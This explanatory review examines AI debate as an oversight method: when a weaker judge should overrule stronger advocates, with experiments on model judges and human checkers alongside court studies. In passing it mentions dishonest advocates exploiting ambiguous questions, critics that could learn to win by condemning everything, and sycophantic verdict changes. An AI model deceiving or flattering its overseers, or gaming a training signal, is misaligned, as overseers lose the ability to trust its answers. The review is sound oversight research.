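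Overruling can mean three things. The judge could reject a premise that both advocates share, such as an assumption in the warehouse case that the fire started at the north wall. The judge could accept everything the advocates say but decide on grounds that neither raised, such as a safety recall of that model of heater. Or the judge could reject one advocate's objection after checking the evidence. For example, if an advocate objected that the heater was unplugged, the judge could ask for the inspector's photograph and see the plug in its socket.

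The photograph gives the judge a specific claim to test and something to test it against. Nobody has pointed to a problem with the north wall, so the judge would have to find one unaided. Neither advocate has had a chance to address the recall, which may have covered heaters from a different year.

The argument against overruling the advocates is that the judge is less capable than they are. If its own opinion were reliable, it would not need them, and its prior beliefs bring in the biases that debate is supposed to correct, as in the 2018 worry about a premise that only the judge disputes. The argument for overruling them is that a judge who only weighs testimony adopts the errors of whichever advocate is more persuasive. When the advocates are copies of one model, it also adopts the errors they share.

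### Judges that did better without the advocates

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared how accurately AI judges answered questions after a debate and alone. They used 128 questions from each of nine collections. The advocates were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest was more accurate after a debate than alone, but all four did best when they were given the text to read.

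The results were less favourable to debate on text questions where the judge could see everything:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the advocates) | Less accurate |

Debate also made no significant difference on questions about images. The researchers suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from advocates no more capable than itself. These models are several generations old, but the pattern suggests that arguments help most when the judge is weaker than the advocates but can still follow them.

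One result suggests that judges should be reluctant to overrule the advocates. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict, accuracy fell or did not change significantly. They suspect that the weaker judges' own reasoning replaced better arguments from the advocates. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, so this may no longer hold.

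The researchers also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge was wrong. Half came from a set of logic problems, and 11 of those 12 errors were mistakes in the judge's own logic. The losing advocate had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. The other 12 concerned common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest advocate chose a reading that suited its answer. Only one required outside information the judge could not get.

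### When the advocate chooses its own answer

One proposal for restraint would give the judge no say in the final answer. Roger (2024), in *Open Consultancy*, proposed letting a consultant choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. The judge scores the consultant's arguments during training, but afterwards the consultant's chosen answer is final.

Suppose the judge accepts the best case for the truth 60% of the time and the best case for the falsehood 50% of the time. If a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, the judge is right 55% of the time. A consultant that knows these rates and can choose its answer will always defend the truth, because the judge accepts it more often, so the judge would be wrong whenever it overruled the consultant.

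The same consultant will always choose the falsehood if it is easier to defend. One reply to the proposal was that a judge without expertise might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible one that it is irrational. Such a judge needs to compare the two arguments. Roger also notes that if the judge learns in training that the consultant is usually right and gives every argument the top score, the consultant can learn nothing more. The judge should therefore score each argument as if somebody else had assigned the answer.

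Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training the consultant and let the judge decide. The judge sided with the consultant about equally often whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, where a second advocate took the opposite side, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices but also rejected more right ones.

Whether that trade improves accuracy depends on how often the advocate chooses correctly. If it is right on a share $q$ of questions, and opposition lowers the judge's accuracy by $x$ on those and raises it by $y$ on the rest, the net change is

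$$(1-q)\,y - q\,x$$

On the hidden-text questions, where $q$ was 88%, the gain $y$ had to be more than seven times the loss $x$ for accuracy to rise. Accuracy did not rise, and open consultancy did better. The ratio of $y$ to $x$ had to exceed only about 5 on the other text questions, where $q$ was 84%, and about 2.4 on the image questions, where $q$ was 71%. On these questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, but weaker judges were still more accurate with a lone consultant.

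Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for training, where the judge most needs to notice when a stronger model is wrong. In an online discussion of these results, Roger objected that he had meant open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, a method that cannot correct the model's own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues replied that they were interested in the verdicts because a model would receive them as feedback in training.

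Roger most wanted to know whether a consultant trained this way would argue for what it believes or for whatever is easiest to defend. In Zhou's later experiment, training without an opponent raised the judge's approval but not accuracy, which may point to the latter. However, that model was rarely right to begin with, so it often had no correct answer to choose.

### Judges that checked the critic's claims

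Elasky and colleagues studied how judges use a critic's claims when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests that determined whether a program was correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy of the model acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

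The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and labelled whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program or testing a rule against the examples.

| Advocate and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
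|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points, and the researchers consider this estimate more robust. Debate therefore raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairings. It had no detectable effect in the other two, where the data rule out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

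Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, and both failed in the other two. When a critic was present, the gpt-oss judge tended to summarise the discussion instead of examining the program.

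Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions, with wrongful approvals falling by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three pairings that improved. Wrongful rejections hardly changed. A second independent consultant did not provide the same benefit on the two programming pairings where the researchers tried it. Rebuttals did not help either, and left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairings that improved.

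### A check that worked and two that did not

One of their transcripts shows a useful check. The problem asks for a tree, a branching diagram with a single root, that has $n$ points and whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including the point itself. The proposer's program rejected a request only if $s$ was smaller than $n$ or above a certain maximum, and it passed only four of the ten hidden tests.

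Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem and one trivial case, ticked off a list of properties and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the lower limit was wrong. The smallest possible sum comes from connecting every other point directly to the root, which gives

$$n + (n-1) = 2n - 1$$

The judge worked through this argument and built a three-point example that neither advocate had tried. The root's subtree has three points and the other two subtrees have one each, so the sum is 5. The program would also accept requests for 3 or 4, which no tree can satisfy, so the judge rejected it. The critic's objection showed where to look, and the judge could test it with simple addition instead of having to trust the critic.

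The gpt-oss judge failed on an easier problem. The critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero, although the critic misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program handled zero separately, and rejected the objection with 99% confidence.

In another case, the proposer and critic both said, correctly, that a program was right. The Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them with its own objection that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the preceding line of code prevented this. The judge then invented two traces of the program that contradicted each other.

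Both failures read like careful checking, but a judge able to run the programs could have avoided them. The researchers suspected that their instructions to distrust the proposer and trace an example independently encouraged such inventions. When they removed these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 rose by about 8 points without a critic and hardly changed in debates. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because it gave more verdicts in an unreadable format.

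### How much the judge added to the critic

A judge could have obtained most of debate's benefit by copying the critic. The published error rates imply these accuracies:

| Advocate and judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
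| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

After a debate, every judge's accuracy was within about three points of its critic's. In the three pairings that improved, the judge started out far less accurate than its critic and ended up about as accurate. The study therefore gives good evidence that the critic must know more than the judge for the judge to improve, but weaker evidence that the judge's checking matters. These two conditions always held or failed together, and five pairings are too few to separate their effects. Also, no person verified the labels for checking.

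A test with a stronger judge also suggests that the gap in ability matters. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model as judge on the same transcripts, macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the judge saw only the solution, but stayed at about 0.84 after a debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.

The same data show how often a judge had something to gain by overruling:

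| Advocate and judge | Solution was wrong when the critic endorsed it | Solution was right when the critic objected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 9% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 21% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 19% | 33% |

On the puzzles, the critics' objections were nearly always sound, so a judge who rejected them would usually have been wrong. In the weakest programming pairing, a third of the objections were false. Critics often made these false objections because they had traced a program incorrectly, and some repeated the false trace after the proposer had corrected it. Checking objections is more useful with such a critic, but the judge in this pairing was also the least capable.

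Agreement between the advocates was a less reliable sign of a correct answer on the puzzles, largely because the critic accepted the proposer's rule without testing it properly. The judges tended to do the same. The Gemini critic endorsed wrong solutions in 8.3% of all debates, and its judge approved wrong solutions in the same share, so the judge probably caught few errors that both advocates had missed.

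The gpt-oss judge did better in this respect. It approved wrong solutions in 13.5% of debates, compared with 17.3% for its critic, so it must have correctly rejected at least 3.8% of all solutions against the advice of both advocates. This judge was more accurate alone than its critic. Rejecting a conclusion both advocates share can improve accuracy if the judge is at least as capable as they are, but such a judge has less to gain from debate.

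These critics had no incentive to deceive, because the instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review that both sides could win, and nobody trained the critics on the verdicts. A judge who copied the critic in the 2026 training experiments would have rejected every correct solution the critic had learned to condemn. But a judge can also be wrong to ignore a critic. One of those experiments found that a judge could be hard to convince even when a critic was rewarded for leading it to the truth.

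### People who research a model's answer

People might be better than language models at independent checking, since they can search for information and take their time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

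For each question, participants gave an initial probability and then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them evaluate its answer.

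Participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19). Someone who copied GPT-4 would have scored 75% without doing any research. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research, but those who overruled the model must have introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research provided some information. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. The suggestions did not help much with this, because experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for wrong answers would guide a non-expert towards the truth.

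Failing to find a contradiction is legitimate evidence, but it should have less effect than this. Suppose that the odds are 3 to 1 that the model is right, and that a search finds a contradiction 30% of the time when the model is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. After an unsuccessful search, the odds should rise to

$$3 \times \frac{0.95}{0.70} \approx 4.1$$

A successful search should lower them to 0.5, or 1 to 2 against the model. Over all the model's wrong answers, the average log-odds should therefore fall, from 1.10 to

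$$0.7 \ln 4.1 + 0.3 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.78$$

They rose in the experiment. Participants apparently gave too much weight to searches that found nothing, or counted every supporting detail as support for the conclusion. They could not easily tell a thorough search from a superficial one in an unfamiliar field.

### Deference as a baseline

An oversight method should do better than simple deference, which means accepting the stronger model's answer unless the judge already knows the answer. This strategy can look like skilled supervision. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and has to guess the rest, for an accuracy of 65% alone, while the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Together they reach

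$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.75 = 82.5\%$$

This beats both the person and the model, but the person never evaluates an argument. It also does not protect the person on the 70% of questions where they need it.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that this explains part of an influential earlier result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did much better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual exam questions and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent none.

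Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so this pattern doesn't show that talking to the model caused errors. But it is consistent with people answering directly when they already knew the answer. The pattern did not appear with QuALITY, where nobody could have known beforehand what happened in the stories.

In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while people who consulted it were right 69% (p = 0.003). People who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy. The researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a leading model. They did not test multi-round debates, so stronger methods might do better.

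### When overruling pays

Suppose a judge must decide whether a solution is correct. Alone, the judge is right 70% of the time, and a critic is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, 1,000 solutions divide as follows:

- Both are right about 595.
- Only the critic is right about 255.
- Only the judge is right about 105.
- Both are wrong about 45.

The judge and the critic disagree about 360 solutions, and the critic is right about 71% of those. A judge with only its initial opinion to go on should therefore follow the critic every time, even though it will abandon a correct opinion 105 times.

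Now suppose the judge investigates each disagreement. If its check exposes a share $d$ of the critic's wrong verdicts and mistakenly rejects a share $f$ of the right ones, the judge's accuracy is

$$0.85 + 0.105\,d - 0.255\,f$$

Overruling after a failed check pays only if $d$ is more than about 2.4 times $f$.

| What the judge does in a disagreement | Wrong verdicts exposed, $d$ | Right verdicts rejected, $f$ | Judge accuracy |
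|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the critic | 0% | 0% | 85.0% |
| Always follows its own opinion | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Uses a poor check | 60% | 40% | 81.1% |
| Uses a better check | 60% | 20% | 86.2% |
| Uses a perfect check | 100% | 0% | 95.5% |

The judge would do better to ignore the poor check, even though it rejects wrong verdicts more often than right ones. A judge can improve accuracy by overruling the critic without being the better classifier, but it needs a check that rarely rejects a sound claim. Adding up the subtree sizes in a three-point tree is such a check, but tracing a long program by hand often is not.

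Rejecting a conclusion that both advocates share requires stronger evidence. If both are independently right 85% of the time and the judge starts out disagreeing with them, the odds in their favour are

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 14$$

To overrule the advocates, a judge needs evidence that is about 14 times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. If the advocates are copies that always make the same mistakes, their agreement counts only once and the threshold returns to 2.4. Real copies probably fall in between. A judge should therefore be more willing to question a premise shared by two copies of a model than one shared by two unrelated experts.

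The judge's 70% might also be unevenly distributed. Someone who knows 40% of the answers for certain and guesses the rest is right 70% of the time overall. By answering those questions directly and following the critic on the others, this judge reaches

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.85 = 91\%$$

Overruling the advocates works only if the judge can tell what it knows. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, almost half of the answers people felt surest of were wrong. A judge with that record should not overrule a critic that is right 85% of the time just because it feels sure.

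The evidence favours following the better-informed advocate by default and overruling only after an informative check. The evidence is strongest where a judge can look at the source, run a program or do a short calculation. In the 2024 experiments, all four judges did best when they could see the source, and Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it first solved the problem itself. Fairly good evidence also weighs against a weaker judge relying on opinion alone, but it comes mostly from models that were not trained to deceive the judge.

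There is much less evidence on shared premises and on grounds that neither advocate raised, because no experiment directly varied either. A judge who notices a new point could ask the advocates about it before ruling, which would at least expose an error like the invented programming bug. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting a judge ask questions, but those tests did not focus on cases where the judge had noticed a new point.

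The default also requires knowing whether the critic or the judge is better informed. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of both on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on debate. A developer would have to repeat the measurement during training, because a critic that was right 85% of the time at the start may later learn to win by condemning everything.

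## Evidence from courts and legal decisions

Kenton and colleagues compared their critic to a defence lawyer. Researchers can use court records to see how much a verdict depends on who argues the case, but they can seldom tell whether the verdict was right, because they usually have no independent way to check it.

### Lawyers assigned by rotation

Comparing the results of good and bad lawyers is usually misleading, because clients and lawyers choose each other. Philadelphia's system for murder defendants avoids this problem. Since April 1993, court staff have assigned every fifth defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and judges have appointed private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

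Many defendants changed lawyers soon after the assignment. Only 59.2% of those assigned a public defender still had one at the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, while 15.5% of the others had acquired one. Those who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as originally assigned and then scaled up the difference. Life sentences went to 26.2% of the defendants assigned private lawyers and 19.5% of those assigned public defenders, which gives an effect of

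$$\frac{26.2 - 19.5}{0.592 - 0.155} \approx 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

Their preferred estimates also adjust for the charges, the defendant's record and similar factors:

| Outcome | Defendants assigned private lawyers | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (not significant) |
| Convicted of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
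| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21.3 points |

Relative to the averages for private lawyers, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The evidence is weakest for murder convictions. Without the adjustments, that reduction is only five percentage points and not statistically significant, and even the adjusted estimate is not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The effects on life sentences and time in prison remain significant after that correction.

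Eloquence probably explains little of the difference between the public defenders' results and the private lawyers'. The private lawyers received $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it didn't, however many hours they spent. Each public defender case had two salaried lawyers, with investigators as needed. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton in interviews that the private lawyers prepared less. Public defenders' clients also pleaded guilty much more often, perhaps to lesser charges, and a plea bargain doesn't require a judge to weigh two arguments.

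There is also some sign of a difference in court. In 89 cases with two defendants, one had a public defender and the other a private lawyer. Of the public defenders' clients, 25 were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of the others. These counts go by the lawyer each defendant actually had, not the one the rotation assigned, so differences between the defendants could explain some of the gap.

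Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, compared lawyers in the Las Vegas public defender's office, which assigned felony cases among them at random. The data cover 76 lawyers and 11,866 cases from 2003 to 2005. Overall, 39% of defendants served time. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th. Clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience served 17% less time on average than clients of a first-year lawyer, but the lawyer's law school ranking made no significant difference.

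Even if 76 lawyers were equally able and handled about 156 cases each, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Abrams and Yoon therefore compared the real spread with simulated data in which every lawyer was equally able, and concluded that the lawyers differed substantially. Here too, some of the difference may come from plea bargaining, since trials were rare.

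In *Make-or-Buy?*, Shem-Tov (2019) studies San Francisco defendants charged in the same case. Shem-Tov argues that public defenders are assigned almost at random in such cases, and finds that they reduced the probability of a prison sentence by 22% and prison time by 10%.

### Why these studies cannot say which verdicts were right

Suppose that public defenders prevent murder convictions for 11 of every 100 defendants, and that a share $i$ of those 11 did not commit murder. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

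$$11\,(2i - 1)$$

Accuracy rises by 11 points if all 11 were innocent of murder, falls by 11 if all were guilty, and stays the same if half were guilty. The court records don't contain $i$, so they are like an experiment that reports an advocate's win rate but not when the advocate was defending the true answer.

The records do imply a minimum error rate. Because the rotation makes the two groups alike, about the same share of each should be guilty of murder. If their conviction rates differ by 11 points, their error rates must add up to at least 11%, so at least one group has an error rate of 5.5% or more. This calculation assumes the estimate is accurate and counts a murderer's plea to a lesser charge as an error, although a court may consider it a reasonable compromise.

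### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in the laboratory

The parties gather and present the evidence in an adversarial procedure, while the judge or another neutral official does so in an inquisitorial one. Economic models give different results on which is better. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly superior, but Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither dominates. In laboratory experiments, researchers have the advantage of writing the case and knowing all the facts.

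Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, had people judge an assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Some of them first read about other cases that led them to expect guilt. That expectation influenced the verdict less when two opposing advocates presented the facts than when one neutral person did. This resembles what the studies of prior belief found, where a second advocate mainly protected judges from being misled. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the facts, so the case had no correct verdict, and the experiment measured resistance to bias rather than accuracy.

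In a follow-up, law students playing the lawyers had to pay for each fact they uncovered. When most of the facts were against a client, that client's lawyer searched harder, so the evidence the judge heard was more evenly split than the full set of facts. This is a disadvantage of giving each side an advocate, because a judge who hears equal amounts from both sides may think a case is close even when three quarters of the evidence points one way.

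Block and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested which procedure was better at revealing a hidden, decisive fact. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only the party harmed by the fact knew about it, but the adversarial one did better when the opponent had a hint.

In the hidden-text experiments, both advocates read the whole source, which favours debate. If an AI system has private information about its own actions, a second system without that information might fail to identify the relevant questions.

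### Jurors, experts and the biases of judges

Jurors often have to choose between two expert witnesses whose evidence they can't assess, much like a judge who hasn't read the story. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a trial about whether a chemical had caused a worker's illness, varying the expert's credentials and how hard the testimony was to follow. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was hard to follow. The mock jurors apparently relied on the content of the testimony unless they couldn't understand it, in which case they relied on the expert's credentials.

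An opposing expert might help by pointing out flaws in the science. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors*, tested this with written trial transcripts in which the first expert's research was either sound or flawed. The opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling sound research from flawed. A debate judge who rejects right and wrong solutions alike after hearing a critic is making a similar mistake. Neither experiment varied the expert's manner, such as confidence or likeability, so they don't show how much manner matters compared with credentials.

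Professional judges also have biases, despite having more practice. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave 167 federal magistrate judges short hypothetical cases. In one, about a man severely injured in an accident, some of the judges first had to rule on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was plainly without merit, yet the judges who considered it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the rest. The low figure had anchored their awards, and an opposing lawyer could not make them forget it by showing that the motion was baseless.

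*Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by the same researchers, argued that judges rely too much on intuition, and recommended giving them more time, requiring more written opinions and using checklists. A checklist would make a judge consider every relevant factor, including those that neither lawyer emphasised. That could reduce the influence of a vivid but weak argument, though the article did not test whether checklists make decisions more accurate.

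### Language models as judges of hard appeals

A judge must give the lawyers a fair hearing but still decide the case, rather than always side with the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) describe this as being "persuadable, but not unduly so" in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, where they measured how far the choice of advocate changed language models' verdicts.

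The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge set-ups then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, always by different advocates. Some set-ups used the same model with different reasoning settings. Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so each should win about half the time if the choice of advocate makes no difference.

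For a pair of advocates with $m_1$ and $m_2$ wins in $n$ trials, the judge's persuadability is

$$\frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

The persuasion score is how far the better advocate's win rate exceeds 50%. Averaged over all pairs, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. A judge that tossed a coin would still score about 0.04 with roughly 100 trials per pair, because the formula counts any imbalance in wins as persuasion. The lowest scores are therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than they look, though all scores were statistically significant. When the most unequal advocates met, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the better one won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

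### When a low score means confusion

A judge can score low on this measure by sticking to its own view of the law, or by being unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. To distinguish these, Suttle and Lillis asked the models to decide each case without arguments and then showed them an argument for the opposite side only. They also repeated the two-sided trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order of the parties reversed. Six of the judges show the range:

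| Judge | Better advocate's win rate, most unequal pair | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument | Verdict changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Mistral Small | 72% | 75% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 58% |

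GPT-5-nano accepted almost any argument presented alone, and when it was given two, their order often decided the verdict. Its first-column score is therefore misleading, because on its own it makes GPT-5-nano look like the most independent judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed its verdict in either test, so its low score probably reflects independent judgment. DeepSeek-chat seems able to recognise the stronger argument and nearly always follows it.

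One-sided argument swayed the Claude models more when they could see their own earlier verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with the user. Two advocates don't present a single user position to agree with, which may be another reason why debate misleads judges less than consultancy does.

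### Order effects and ordinary noise

Eight of the 20 model judges had a significant preference for one position, with three preferring the party presented first and five the party presented second. Reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters for nearly all the models, because the verdicts changed more than the models' answers varied without arguments.

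That comparison probably makes the order effect look larger than it is. Without arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time, so a single run departed from it 8% of the time. But reversing the order means comparing two runs, and either can depart from the usual answer. If a model gives its usual answer with probability $c$, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability

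$$2c(1-c)$$

For $c = 0.92$ this is about 15%. The true figure lies between 8% and 15% because some cases are more stable than others. Gemini's 11% falls inside that range, so noise could account for all of it if arguments don't change how noisy the model is. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the range is 3% to 6%, well below the observed 18%, so order seems to have affected its verdicts.

### Legal content, style and human opinion

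A better advocate may find a legal point that the other missed, or make the same point more elegantly. To separate these two effects, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had used. If the strong advocates stood out because of their content, the summary should have helped the weak ones catch up. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but not significantly for any of them.

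Suttle and Lillis also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy seeing the real arguments. That copy won more often in all eight matches, before four different judges, but by small margins. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest was statistically significant by itself. They treat the eight wins as strong evidence (p = 0.004), though eight matches between the same two models are not really independent. The benefit was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker model, which supports the idea that weaker advocates lack content.

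They also find evidence for content by comparing countries. Models' legal knowledge is probably strongest for American law, and most judges were more persuadable in the American cases than in the Irish ones. Style alone doesn't obviously explain that difference. But with only five cases per country, the difference may come from the particular cases used. Unlike the detective-story experiment, none of these tests held the content fixed while changing the style, so they can't show how much style contributed.

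The number of points in an argument had no consistent effect. All four Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more points, and both Gemini 3 Pro judges favoured the one who made fewer. Arguments based mainly on the text of a law did better than those based mainly on its purpose, but lawyers may rely on purpose when the text favours the other side.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The models may be responding to something that people don't value, but the graduates agreed only slightly more often than chance, so their ratings are a poor test of this.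 Suttle and Lillis suggest comparing the models with senior lawyers and judges.

Competent judges had disagreed about every one of these cases, so the experiment, like the studies of real lawyers, has no correct verdicts to measure decisions against. It therefore can't show whether the more persuadable models decided better or worse.

### What courts have that most AI debates lack

Trials have other safeguards besides the two competing advocates. Courts exclude some evidence, assign a burden of proof, often require reasons for decisions, and allow appeals. Many of these safeguards serve fairness, and researchers have rarely tested whether they make verdicts more accurate.

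Rules of evidence are meant to keep misleading material from influencing a decision, but a judge usually has to see the material to rule on whether to exclude it. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that judges often could not disregard material they had ruled inadmissible, such as a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege. Software can avoid this problem for unverified quotations by removing them before the judge reads anything. In the hidden-text experiments, software checks quotations this way, but it doesn't exclude material that is genuine but misleading.

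A burden of proof decides which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It can improve accuracy if one side is more likely to have proof, as in Shin's model. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, experimentally tested Shin's prediction that the two procedures respond differently when the decisive facts stay hidden. This prediction concerns who wins such cases rather than how often the verdict is right.

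In criminal trials the burden deliberately gives up some accuracy. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means convicting only when the probability of guilt exceeds

$$\frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

If conviction requires more than 80% certainty, a well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure of guilt must acquit, and will be wrong in four out of five such cases. Developers who consider it worse to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one could set a similarly high threshold for an AI judge, though this would make it somewhat less accurate overall.

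Written reasons let others check how a judge reached a verdict, provided the verdict follows from them. Suttle and Lillis noticed that their model judges, after writing out their reasoning, occasionally named a winner that seemed to contradict it. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, asking judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate. Neither finding shows whether a judge decides more carefully when somebody will review the reasons.

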